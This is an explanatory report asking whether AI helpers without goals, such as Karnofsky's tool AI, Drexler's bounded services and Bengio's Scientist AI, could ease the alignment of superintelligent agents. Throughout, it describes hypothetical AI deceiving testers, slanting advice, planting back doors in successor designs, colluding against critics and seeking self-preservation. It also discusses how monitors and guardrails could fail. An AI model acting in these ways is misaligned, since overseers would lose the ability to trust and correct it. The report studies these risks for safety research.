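# Can AI systems without goals make it substantially easier to align superintelligent agents?

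## The question and what counts as a system without goals

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try reliably to do what its overseers intend. It is most serious for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, because overseers could not check such a system's work by doing it themselves. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to help with alignment, and want those systems to have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, with three uses: speeding up ordinary science, checking the actions that other AI systems propose, and helping people build superintelligence more safely.

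Staying switched on and gathering resources help with nearly any goal, so a capable system that pursues one has a reason to do both, and sometimes a reason to deceive the people in charge of it. Bengio and colleagues base much of their worry about AI agents on this argument. If an AI helper for alignment research had goals too, somebody would have to align it before trusting its advice. A helper without goals would avoid this problem, provided that people can build one and that it is capable enough to be useful.

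### Agency as a matter of degree

In this report, a goal is an outcome that a system selects its outputs to bring about. An agentic system, or agent, pursues a goal by choosing outputs for their effect on the world, usually over many steps. A non-agentic system's outputs may affect the world, but it does not choose them for those effects. For example, a weather model is non-agentic if it gives a 70 per cent chance of rain because rain followed on 70 per cent of past days with similar skies, even if people change their plans in response. It would be an agent if it gave 90 per cent because the higher figure keeps drivers off wet roads, even though that goal is well-intentioned.

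*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers still do not agree on how to define an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven widely varying definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, includes anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which, read generously, includes a thermostat. One from 2023 requires actions that consistently serve goals over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour beforehand.

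Most recent work treats agency as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four different ones, which are how little the operator needs to specify about the method, how directly the system affects the world, how far it behaves as if built for a particular objective, and how far ahead it plans. Bengio and colleagues say the degree of agency depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the range of actions open to a system).

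Each list groups goals with power or independence, but a system can have one without the other. A program that pays a company's staff every month without supervision has autonomy and direct effects, but it pursues no goal. Bengio and colleagues give the opposite case of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Removing a system's internet access therefore lowers its agency on these scales without removing any of its goals. The system also keeps some affordances, since even in a sealed computer it can influence the people who read its answers. This influence matters a great deal when the system's whole job is to advise people.

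### Three places where a goal can sit

A goal can be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. It can also be in the scaffold, the ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and acts on its outputs, or in the person making the request. The same model can illustrate all three cases.

Suppose engineers train a language model only to predict how a text continues. A safety researcher shows it the training plan for another AI system and asks how likely that system is to hide mistakes from its testers. The model returns a probability and stops. The researcher supplies the purpose and decides what to do with the answer. The answer can still lead to harm, but only if someone chooses to act on it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) contrasts chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on their output (for instance, by running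 malicious code), with agents, which can cause harm directly (for instance, by hacking websites).

Suppose an engineer puts the same model inside a loop. The scaffold supplies a written goal, such as finding out why the other system fails its honesty tests, and prompts the model for the next step. It carries out that step, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again. The model's weights have not changed, but the whole system now selects steps for what they will achieve. Bengio and colleagues concede that their own design could be used this way, because a user could ask it what to do to reach some goal and keep giving it the observations that follow each action. The user could do this by hand, without special software. Degree of agency therefore belongs to the whole working system, not to the model alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also assess whole systems, with separate profiles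 for ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chat program and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tools.

In the last set-up, the engineers continue training the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, on long tasks where the reward depends on the final result. This time the weights do change, and they may now include a tendency to choose outputs for their results. It is hard to say which results the model would pursue. *What goals will AIs have?* lists competing hypotheses about future language-model agents trained in roughly this way, with considerations for and against each. One danger is goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but different behaviour afterwards.

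Suppose the researcher then deletes the loop and puts the original question to this model. The exchange looks the same as it did at the start, with one question and one probability. But the answer now comes from weights shaped by reward for results, and the model might skew the probability to bring about some later effect. The lack of visible deliberation would not rule this out. Bengio and colleagues mention chess networks that propose a move instantly, without searching through possible continuations, yet still do a form of implicit planning that they learned in training.

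Saying that a system only answers questions therefore describes its interface. A system restricted in this way is usually called an oracle, and it may or may not be an agent. Ordinary chatbots are doubtful examples of non-agentic systems, even without tools. Bengio and colleagues say that general-purpose models are currently trained both to predict text and to give answers that human labellers will like. Training a model to give answers people like pushes it some way towards choosing its words for their effect on the reader, though how far is an empirical question.

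The location of the goal also determines what a safeguard has to do. If the goal is in the weights, developers need a different training method or a way to inspect what the network has learned. If it is in the scaffold, it is written in code or plain language, so an auditor can read it, and the developer can restrict who runs the loop. If it is in the person, developers need rules on access and misuse. The hope that systems without goals will make alignment easier is mainly about goals in the weights, and secondarily about goals in the scaffold. It is compatible with goals in the person, since every tool serves somebody's purpose.

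### The claim and its four conditions

The claim is that people can build an AI system that does not choose its outputs for their effects, and that using this system would make it substantially easier to align superintelligent agents.

The question is narrower than whether non-agentic AI would be good. In the first essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "solving" the problem from "avoiding" it. A society avoids the problem if it never builds superintelligent agents, and it might still get most of the benefits of superintelligence from non-agentic systems. That could be the better outcome, but it wouldn't involve aligning an agent. His intermediate category, "handling" the problem, covers a society that builds such agents and stays safe but can't safely use their main abilities, perhaps because it uses the agents only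 under tight restrictions. A guardrail, a model that estimates the harm of a proposed action and blocks it above a set threshold, fits best in this category because it stops bad actions without changing the agent's goals. It could still help with alignment indirectly, by making an agent with unknown aims safer to study.

Carlsmith also aims only for a minimal superintelligence. It must be vastly better than human experts at basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible, but it need not be anywhere near the most powerful AI that could exist. Once people can safely use a minimal superintelligence, they can ask it for help with aligning the next one. So a helper would only have to work until an aligned agent was capable enough to take over its role.

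Four things then need to hold.

1. Developers can build the helper, and it stays free of goals as they make it more capable and put it to use.
2. The helper is capable enough to be useful for alignment research or oversight, beyond what cheap existing tools provide.
3. Its help works on agents stronger than itself, so that a capability gap between agent and helper does not make its predictions or warnings worthless.
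4. It arrives before the agents it is meant to help align, and the developers of those agents actually use it.

If the four conditions were independent and each had a probability of 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of all four holding would be 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Someone could therefore think each condition is as likely as not to hold and still think it unlikely that all four do.

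The conditions are linked, however, and the answer depends heavily on how. Each probability in the product should therefore be conditional on the earlier conditions holding. Suppose high capability mostly comes from reward on long tasks, and such training tends to produce goals. Then a helper that has stayed free of goals is probably weak. If the chance that a goal-free helper is useful drops to 0.2 and the other factors stay at 0.5, the total falls to 0.025. But a helper good enough to contribute to alignment research might usually also understand agents somewhat more capable than itself. Raising the third factor to 0.9 and leaving the others at 0.5 brings the total to about 0.11. If each of the four conditions has an overall probability of 0.5, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Timing adds another link, because a more capable helper probably takes longer to build.

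Any such product is also limited because it treats each condition as either met or not met. A guardrail that catches a third of dangerous actions, or a predictor that works only on slightly stronger agents, would still be useful. The calculation is better for showing where people disagree than for deciding how hopeful to be.

### Easier than what

Whether a system without goals makes alignment "substantially easier" depends on the comparison. Researchers with a non-agentic helper can be compared with researchers working without AI, or with a team that uses supervised agents as helpers.

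A non-agentic helper faces a fairly low bar when the alternative is humans working alone, and most of the argument is over what counts as "substantially" easier. The bar is higher when the alternative is an agent, because the helper must be trustworthy enough to make up for whatever it lacks in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety study takes researchers 100 hours unaided. An agent can do all of it, but its overseers can't rule out that it has slanted the results, so they spend 70 hours checking. A predictor, which only returns probabilities for statements, does half the study and leaves 50 hours of human work plus 10 hours of checking. That totals 60 hours, so the predictor beats both alternatives. If better supervision then cuts the checking of the agent to 20 hours, the agent easily beats the predictor, although the predictor still saves 40 hours compared with humans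 alone.

A system without goals could also be better than an agent but no better than nothing. This would be true of a harmless, nearly useless predictor if agents' help were so untrustworthy that it did net damage. Bengio and colleagues explicitly make the comparison with agents when they call building smarter AI particularly dangerous to attempt with agentic systems. Carlsmith places much of his hope in AIs short of full superintelligence that could radically improve the safety situation, but his description doesn't require them to lack goals.

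### Agents by design and agents by accident

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a 2019 commentary by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, diagrams the hypotheses on which AI alignment researchers disagree, with arrows showing how one belief supports another. One question it covers is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be best modelled as a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent. Cottier and Shah define AGI as a system that matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, and they state explicitly that it need not be an agent. Two other boxes in the diagram give different reasons why it might be one.

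In "Incentive for agentive AGI?", Cottier and Shah ask whether systems built like goal-directed agents offer a worthwhile advantage over other broadly superintelligent systems. They list three reasons why they might. Agents may be significantly more efficient, people may find them easier to think about, and people may want human-like agents for their own sake. But even a gain in efficiency might not justify the risk or difficulty, and developers could settle for something like Eric Drexler's collection of specialised AI services.

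"Incidental agentive AGI?" concerns whether agentive AGI will develop out of something that people or other AI systems build for another purpose. Two neighbouring boxes describe possible ways this could happen. "Convergent rationality" is the idea that any sufficiently capable system ends up reasoning from goals to means, though the commentary expresses confusion about whether this is a theoretical property, a human way of framing things, or just another name for the incentive. "Mesa-optimisation" is when one optimisation process produces another optimiser with its own aims. The historical example given is natural selection, which optimised for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who pursue pleasure even when it does nothing for their fitness.

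The two hypotheses threaten different conditions of the claim. A strong incentive would still allow a goal-free helper, but it suggests that the helper will be too weak to be useful or that developers will not use it in time. Incidental agency threatens the first condition, because developers try to build a system without goals and get one with goals anyway. A helper that slanted a few answers to bring about some outcome would fail this condition, even if it were not the unbounded, unitary agent of the diagram.

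Writers do not always distinguish the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that tools "naturally evolve toward agency", which sounds accidental, but the forces it describes are economic. A system that can be told to increase customer satisfaction is worth more than one that must be told to send each email, so companies have a reason to build agents on purpose, and they are doing so. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Salesforce, which aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025. So one part of the incentive question, whether people will want agents, has largely been answered since 2019. Sales of office software are weak evidence about whether agents have a large enough advantage in alignment research to make a non-agentic helper pointless, and even weaker evidence about whether a system trained only to predict would acquire goals on its own. To answer that last question, researchers have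 to look at what particular training methods produce.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) later built on the diagram with a software model that can take probability estimates for such hypotheses. Estimates for this question should treat the two kinds of agency separately, because evidence that agents earn more money should change the estimate for agency that arises from incentives but barely change the estimate for agency that arises by accident.

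## The case that helpers without goals would ease alignment

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1966 that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. One worry was that such a machine might not be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a phrase Eric Drexler quotes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) when describing the usual picture of AI risk. A machine that would honestly explain how to control it is already docile, so people would have to solve much of the control problem before they could trust the explanation.

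Relying on a separate AI helper is circular in the same way if the helper has goals. Suppose developers ask a capable agent to review the training plan for its successor. If the agent wants the successor to share its goals, it has a reason to approve a plan with a flaw that only it has noticed. The developers would need to align the agent before relying on its review, but alignment is what they wanted help with. People who favour helpers without goals think they would avoid this circularity. Their argument can be written as six premises and a conclusion.

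1. People who are trying to align superintelligent agents would benefit greatly from very capable AI help.
2. A capable helper with goals may have a reason to slant its help.
3. Finding out whether it does so, or removing the reason, is about as hard as the problem it was meant to help with.
4. A helper without goals has no reason to slant its help.
5. Developers can build a helper without goals that is capable enough to do a large part of the work.
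6. People can find and correct honest mistakes much more easily than deliberate deception.

The conclusion is that aligning superintelligent agents would be substantially easier with a helper that has no goals than without AI or with helpers that have goals.

Supporters argue for some of these premises and mostly assume others. They claim that a helper with goals may slant its help because staying switched on and gathering resources serve nearly any goal. A helper without goals has no reason to slant its help, almost by definition, but whether a particular system really lacks goals is a separate question. Drexler and others argue at length that such helpers can be capable enough, mainly from how engineers already build software. Supporters argue much less for the claim that checking a helper with goals is as hard as the original problem. That claim is doubtful when the helper is much weaker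 than the agent it helps to align, and people who want supervised agents to do the helping reject it. They could still agree that a helper without goals is better than no AI help at all.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied how to give a superintelligent AI goals that would be good for humanity. The institute called an AI with such goals Friendly. Karnofsky's second objection, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

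His main example is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the result. No part of the program is designed to get the driver to follow the route, so tricking people would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that share a first step. Let f(a, D) be the predicted outcome of action a, given a fixed data set D, and let U score outcomes by what the user asked for. Both programs find the action with the highest score:

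a* = argmax U(f(a, D)), taken over all the actions a that the program considers.

An agent then carries out a*, whereas a tool displays it, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that scored well. The tool's instructions include a maximisation, but the tool is never instructed to maximise anything through what it displays, so Karnofsky sees no reason to expect the display to be deceptive. He distinguishes the tool, which has no wishes, from two kinds of oracle. One, which the institute had discussed, is a hostile AI that people keep in a box and force to answer. The other would have a carefully designed wish to be helpful, which would probably be as hard to get right as Friendliness.

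The argument works only if programmers can separate scoring possible actions from executing them. Karnofsky's evidence is that practically all software at the time could run as a tool. Even Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with their scores. He also suspects intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking any, though he is "not highly confident" of this. The evidence from existing software is weaker now that companies build agents on purpose. A neural network may also have no scoring step that a programmer wrote and can read. Its developers can still prevent execution by giving it no tools, but they can't tell from the code what training selected its answers for.

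Karnofsky accepts that some routes to AGI, such as copying and enhancing a human mind without understanding it, may rule out a tool mode. He replies that most of these routes would also rule out the institute's plan of designing the AI's goals. This is a fair answer to the institute, but it doesn't help someone who has to build a trustworthy helper out of a neural network.

Karnofsky had already defended the idea in a published email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn's main worry is the prediction function f. He argues that a program that can predict the outcome of any action must itself be a general intelligence, so calling it a function may just hide the problem. He asks whether its developers could guarantee that it wouldn't seize more computers to answer an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer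 science. Karnofsky answers that prediction is only a calculation on existing data and hardware, and that people routinely imagine actions without performing them. In the 2012 critique he adds that if more data would help, the tool can report this and let people decide whether to collect it. His replies describe a safe predictor well, but they don't show how to make sure that a very capable one fits the description.

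Tallinn also points out how easily someone could turn a tool into an agent. A short "master" program could repeatedly ask the tool which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send that data. Karnofsky agrees that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but is more worried about a person using it to take over the world. Tool AI removes the helper's own motive to deceive, but in both of these cases the goal comes from the scaffold or the user.

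Karnofsky also thought that tools would probably make the institute's existing research pointless. Tallinn replied that this required a tool to be the first AGI, to have no side effects, and never to help create a different kind of AGI. He put the chance of all three below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. A tool could make alignment easier under weaker conditions, even if older research stayed useful and the tool was only one of several early systems. But its predictions would still have to be free of side effects, and people would need time to use it before somebody put it in a loop.

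### No motive to deceive does not mean accurate

Karnofsky says that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he denies that it would do so on purpose. A helper with no motive can therefore still give dangerously bad advice.

For example, suppose a predictor is trained on thousands of published experiments, nearly all on models weaker than the people testing them. Researchers ask it whether a new way of training honesty will work on a superintelligent agent. The predictor gives a 95 per cent chance because the method worked in nearly every experiment. The true chance could be far lower if very capable agents behave honestly only when testers could catch them lying. In that case, the prediction would mislead the researchers even though the predictor has no goal of misleading anyone.

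Testing is more informative when a helper has no motive to deceive. Suppose a helper answers 1,000 questions, and researchers check a random 100 and find five errors. They can estimate that about 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, because the helper isn't more careful with answers that will be checked. A deceptive helper that could guess which questions people are able to check might answer all of those correctly and lie on the rest. This is good support for the premise that honest mistakes are easier to correct, at least for ordinary questions. The support is weakest for the questions that matter most to alignment, since nobody can take a random sample of superintelligent agents and see how they turned out.

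Training can also reintroduce a motive to mislead. Drexler's report distinguishes advice optimised for results from advice optimised for results given the client's choice. Suppose an adviser helps a laboratory choose between two experiments. If training rewards the adviser whenever the project succeeds, it may learn to exaggerate the better option's prospects so that the laboratory is more likely to choose it. If training instead rewards accurate estimates of what would follow from each choice, the adviser's reward doesn't depend on whether the project succeeds. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". For example, a company could start with an honest predictor and gradually turn it into a flatterer because customers prefer flattery.

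### Ways to help

The most direct way for a predictor without goals to help is to speed up alignment research. Suppose a team has 40 ideas for training an AI system not to hide its mistakes, but can test only eight, and four of the 40 would work. If the team picks at random, it will find 0.8 working methods on average. If it tests the predictor's top eight and three of them work, it finds nearly four times as many. The predictor doesn't need to be very reliable, because the experiments will show which of its top picks fail. Its worst errors are ranking good ideas too low to be tested.

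A helper that wrote proofs and suggested conjectures would also speed up research. Its lack of goals would matter little for formal proofs, because software can check every step no matter who wrote it, but would matter more for conjectures and definitions. A helper with goals could steer researchers towards a definition of honesty that leaves out the kind of deception it plans to use, and every proof that used this definition could still be correct.

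Karnofsky expects teams of people and computers to surpass unaided people in every field, including the study of intelligence, before computers do so alone. In his exchange with Tallinn, he imagines a "philosopher AI" that does only philosophy, at a superhuman level, and could quickly make the Singularity Institute's existing work obsolete. Tallinn objects that one can't just assume such a team of people and computers. He had found that people who built narrow AI were usually unaware of the safety problem, so a useful helper might exist for years without anyone asking it the right questions.

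Helpers could also judge the actions that an agent proposes, as Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to do. Drexler suggests training models to predict human approval and disapproval. The training material would include news, history, fiction, law, philosophy and advice columns. Crowd-sourced challenges would help find where the models fail. He stresses that such a model is not itself a rational agent, though it could help make agents safe.

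Suppose an agent that runs a laboratory's computers proposes to delete old log files to free storage. A model estimates how people would react if they understood the consequences, and an overseer blocks the deletion if the predicted disapproval is high. Human reviewers could do this for a few actions a day, but not for thousands an hour. But the model's estimate depends on the information it has about the action. If the logs contain evidence of the agent's earlier misconduct and nothing in the request reveals this, the model may correctly predict that people would approve the request as written.

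A helper could also make the agent easier to design. Karnofsky suggests using a tool to test any goal that people want to give an agent. *Tools versus agents*, a discussion of his proposal, gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, either to kill everyone or to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan. A tool would list both, so before anything acted on the goal, the designers would learn that they had stated it badly. They could then revise it and ask again.

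This is harder with modern agents, whose goals come from training and not from a written specification. A helper would therefore need to predict what goal a given set of tasks and rewards would produce. To do this well, it would have to understand how neural networks generalise, which is a large part of the alignment problem. So this route is probably the most useful one, as well as the most difficult for the helper.

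Finally, helpers without goals might do enough useful work that people could put off building superintelligent agents. A drug company could have a predictor rank millions of compounds and its chemists test the best ones, without ever needing an agent to run the whole programme. The delay would help with alignment only if researchers used the extra time to work on it, and it would require competitors to wait too. Tallinn gave "nontrivial but significantly below 50%" as the probability that teams using narrow AI would prevent AGI, for instance by making a world government possible. Karnofsky thinks that anyone reckless enough to launch an agent in a race for power would ignore safety research anyway and would have to be stopped by security measures, which implies that useful tools would not end the race by themselves.

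### Drexler's many bounded services

Drexler describes in more detail how people could have superintelligent abilities without a superintelligent agent, in a model he calls comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and together the services cover nearly everything people want done.

Drexler's main example is a translation system, which takes in one text, produces another and stops. It might translate better if it knew a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, perhaps more than any person. But if developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, any computation not spent on the translation is wasted. Self-preservation and extra resources would not help it finish the current document. Drexler concludes that even superintelligent knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour.

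Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. As AI progresses, it will gradually automate more human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. By 2019 programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still defined what to search through. On this account, AI can improve AI very quickly without any one system rewriting itself. One of the services would develop new services, which would make the whole collection general. Agents would be products that people could order, and Drexler argues that a fully general agent would offer no unique and substantial value.

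If he is right, developers can get the capability from many limited parts and don't need a single brilliant helper without goals. But he includes stable, task-oriented agents among his services, and these are agents in the sense used here. The argument therefore supports narrow tasks and bounded goals more strongly than having no goals. He also says the services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors. He wants more research into whether selection pressures could produce strategic behaviour in systems that are nominally not agents.

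AI development since 2019 has only partly followed this picture. A single language model can now translate, write programs and give advice, whereas Drexler described separate systems for such tasks. In a later post, Drexler argues that language models can readily play the different roles in his designs. Developers can still divide the work this way, but systems built on one model have more in common than separately developed services would.

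### Safety without trusting any single AI

Drexler also offers a way out of the circle that doesn't depend on helpers lacking goals. The argument first appeared in the 2019 report, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) repeats it as part of a scheme for organising advanced AI. Some systems compete to propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while further systems monitor the work and report to people. Together, these systems could have superintelligent abilities without a superintelligence being in charge.

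The usual objection is that very capable systems would collude against the people using them. Drexler assumes that each system might deceive, and asks what would make joint deception fail. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, six opposite conditions that make it harder, and ordinary design choices that produce the conditions that make it harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Design choice |
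|---|---|---|
| there are few systems | there are many | use several systems to propose competing answers |
| a lie works even if some systems refuse to join in | a lie fails unless every system joins in | add varied critics, any one of which can expose a bad answer |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict | train proposers and critics for opposing tasks |
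| any two systems can communicate | information flows through a few narrow channels | connect systems only where the work requires it |
| they interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | each decision stands alone and little is visible | use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
| all of them know these facts | they lack shared knowledge of their strategic situation | give each system only the information its task needs |

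Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to make these choices anyway, because competing proposals and varied critics also catch ordinary errors. He explicitly assumes that superintelligent question-answering systems are possible and that developers can control what information each one receives. He supports his claim that collusion "can readily be avoided" with elementary game theory and comparisons with human institutions, such as auditors and competitors, rather than experiments.

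The benefit depends heavily on how different the critics are. Suppose ten critics review a dangerous answer, and each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. If their chances are independent, the answer gets past all ten about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the critics are so similar that they all speak up or all stay silent, it gets through 70 per cent of the time, as it would with one critic. Adding critics also produces more false objections. If each one wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good answers, ten independent critics will raise at least one objection to about 40 per cent of them. People would then have to settle many disputes about questions they couldn't answer themselves.

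Systems much smarter than their designers might also cooperate in ways the designers didn't foresee. They might not need to exchange any messages if each could predict that the others would stay silent and all of them expected to gain. Drexler answers that a deceiver would have to count on the silence of every critic, including critics rewarded in training for exposing it. His argument requires only that some arrangement prevents collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute it. Developers would still need to know whether their own arrangement worked, and successful collusion would look just like honest agreement.

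One way to test critics is to plant known flaws in some answers and count how many they report. Critics with goals might recognise the planted flaws and report only those. Critics without goals would have no reason to treat planted and real flaws differently, so their score on realistic planted flaws would be a fair guide to how many real ones they catch. If one critic turned out to have a hidden goal, the others might still expose it. Non-agentic question-answering systems are central to Drexler's plan.

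## Scientist AI and its safety argument

Drexler's scheme relies on question-answering systems without goals, but he assumes that developers can build them. Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for building them. Bengio and colleagues described it without equations in February 2025, and Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, that June to develop it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then made a mathematical argument for the safety of its central component, a neural network predictor. "Disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in what its answers bring about.

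### What people would use it for

Bengio and colleagues want to use the system in ordinary science to assign probabilities to competing theories and suggest experiments that would distinguish between them. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data. An experiment's value is its expected information gain, which is how much its result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right.

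Alignment researchers could use the same method. Take an agent that has behaved honestly in every test so far. It may be honest everywhere, or only when it detects a test, and each theory has a probability of 0.5. Another ordinary test would be worthless because both theories predict honest behaviour. A disguised test would be much better. If an agent that is honest everywhere passes it with probability 0.9, and an agent that is honest only in tests passes with probability 0.1, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

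There are far too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose informative ones. But a system that searches for information might find a way to tamper with its source, so they would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and have the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check an agent's proposed actions. It could also help developers during training by flagging dangerous behaviour, generating stress tests and suggesting safer modifications to the agent. This second use would help with alignment in the full sense, because it would change the agent itself.

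The remaining use is research on building superintelligence safely. Bengio and colleagues propose using the system to investigate whether and how people can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, even as its computing power grows. They also want to know whether the assurances could be certain or only probabilistic, and whether there is a research path with strong assurances at every step.

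Bengio and colleagues argue for using Scientist AI here mainly because an untrusted agent could sabotage the design of its successor, for instance by proposing code with a back door that people cannot detect. Scientist AI's advantage over human researchers working alone would have to be research ability, and the proposal gives little detail on this. It lists questions to ask the system but does not work through an alignment problem to show how a predictor would help solve it.

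Bengio and colleagues also accept that safe superintelligent agents may be impossible. In that case, Scientist AI would have given people a reason not to build superintelligent agents. They would want a safe superintelligent agent mainly to defend against a rogue system, because regulations and treaties can reduce the risk that somebody builds a rogue system but cannot eliminate it.

### Separating claims from facts

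Language models learn to imitate what people write, including their mistakes, flattery and threats. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes sycophancy and unintended goals to the models' later training to please users. Scientist AI would start by treating the data differently, using a method called contextualization.

Contextualization turns each piece of text into a record that someone communicated something. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page that claims the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record contains only the fact that the society made this claim in 2025. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements go into the data as facts.

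The distinction matters for safety as well as accuracy. The predictor treats a memoir in which a prisoner plans an escape as evidence about the prisoner. It has to explain why someone wrote those words, but training does not reward it for producing similar ones. Bengio and colleagues think this removes one of the main ways a model could pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

Training then aims at a Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would believe after seeing the data. It starts with a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal explanations of the world and favours shorter ones. The posterior probability of a statement y in a context x, given a dataset Dₙ of n records, is

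Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

For example, suppose a company announces that its training method stops models from deceiving testers. Before the announcement, the probability that the method works was 0.2. The company would announce success with probability 0.9 if the method worked and, because it has a product to sell, with probability 0.5 if it didn't. After the announcement, the probability is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.31. A model trained to continue the company's press release would write that the method works.

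Nobody can calculate such a posterior exactly for the whole world, so developers would train a network, Q, to approximate it. The training objective reaches zero only when Q matches the posterior on every query. Bengio and colleagues had already stressed in 2025 that each question must have only one best answer. If several answers scored equally well, something other than the evidence would determine which one the network gave, and a hidden goal could influence that choice. More computing power should bring Q closer to the single best answer, so they expect Scientist AI to become both safer and more accurate as it grows.

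A predictor is "honest", in the narrow sense used here, if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, and not on the effects those answers will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

### The Explainer

Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the records would describe what somebody said, so the network might become good at predicting claims but learn little about answering plain factual questions. Bengio and colleagues address this with a second model, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that could help explain a record or answer a query. Whenever a record contains someone's claim that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements. Q assigns each statement a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well they account for the records. The network therefore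 practices answering factual questions even in fields where no record directly states a fact.

The Explainer also helps when the system is in use. If a researcher asks how likely an agent is to hide mistakes from its testers, the Explainer might propose the statement that the agent can recognise tests. Suppose Q assigns this statement a probability of 0.6, and assigns hidden mistakes a probability of 0.5 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false. The overall probability of hidden mistakes is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. In practice the system would average over several sets of statements. The researcher could also see which statements the answer depended on, and run an experiment to check whether the agent can recognise tests.

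This works only if the network comes to treat "X is true" as meaning that X is true, rather than something like "most informed people would say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that facts explain more of the data than theories about what people say. A single fact about a chemical can account for laboratory measurements, textbook entries in ten languages and reports from people who swallowed it, while a theory about what people say would need a separate explanation for each. They present the network's learning the factual meaning as an assumption that developers should test, for instance by comparing its answers about whether a statement is true with its answers about whether people would say it.

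The assumption looks reasonable for chemistry but is weaker for superintelligent agents, because no one has measured how they behave and the records would be mostly opinions. If experts share a mistaken belief about such agents, "experts believe X" explains their writing just as well as "X is true" does. A careful predictor should then give an uncertain answer, which might not help researchers much.

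Another objection is that philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all. Contextualization avoids this dispute during training, because everyone can agree that a particular person said torture is wrong. Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee that the predictor will arrive at moral truths.

### Training that ignores consequences

A training process is consequence invariant if it never rewards a model for the effects of its deployed outputs. This condition applies to the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice among its saved versions. The model can still forecast the effects of its own answers. For example, developers could train it to estimate how a market would react to a published price forecast, and penalise it for departing from the evidence, but they could not reward it because the market then moved in a direction they liked.

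The rule covers how developers choose among models as well as the code they write. If a company released ten predictors and kept the one whose advice led to the most successful projects, it would be selecting for consequences, even if each training run had followed the rule. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid choosing among saved versions by how well their predictions turned out after deployment. They allow developers to add later observations to the dataset and train again, but only as ordinary records.

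A common objection is that accuracy is itself a goal. A system with that goal might seize more computers, as Tallinn feared, or make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues answer that training scores the predictor's outputs against a fixed dataset, so changing the world cannot improve its score. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

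This answer removes the reward for influencing the world, but a goal could still arise by accident. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to think this unlikely. A theory of the world that contained a hidden agenda would need a longer description, and ten extra bits would cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Working out a secret plan would also use computing capacity that the network needs for prediction. The first argument applies most clearly to the theories to which the posterior assigns probabilities. But developers would deploy a neural network that approximates the posterior, and a goal in the network's weights need not appear in any of those theories.

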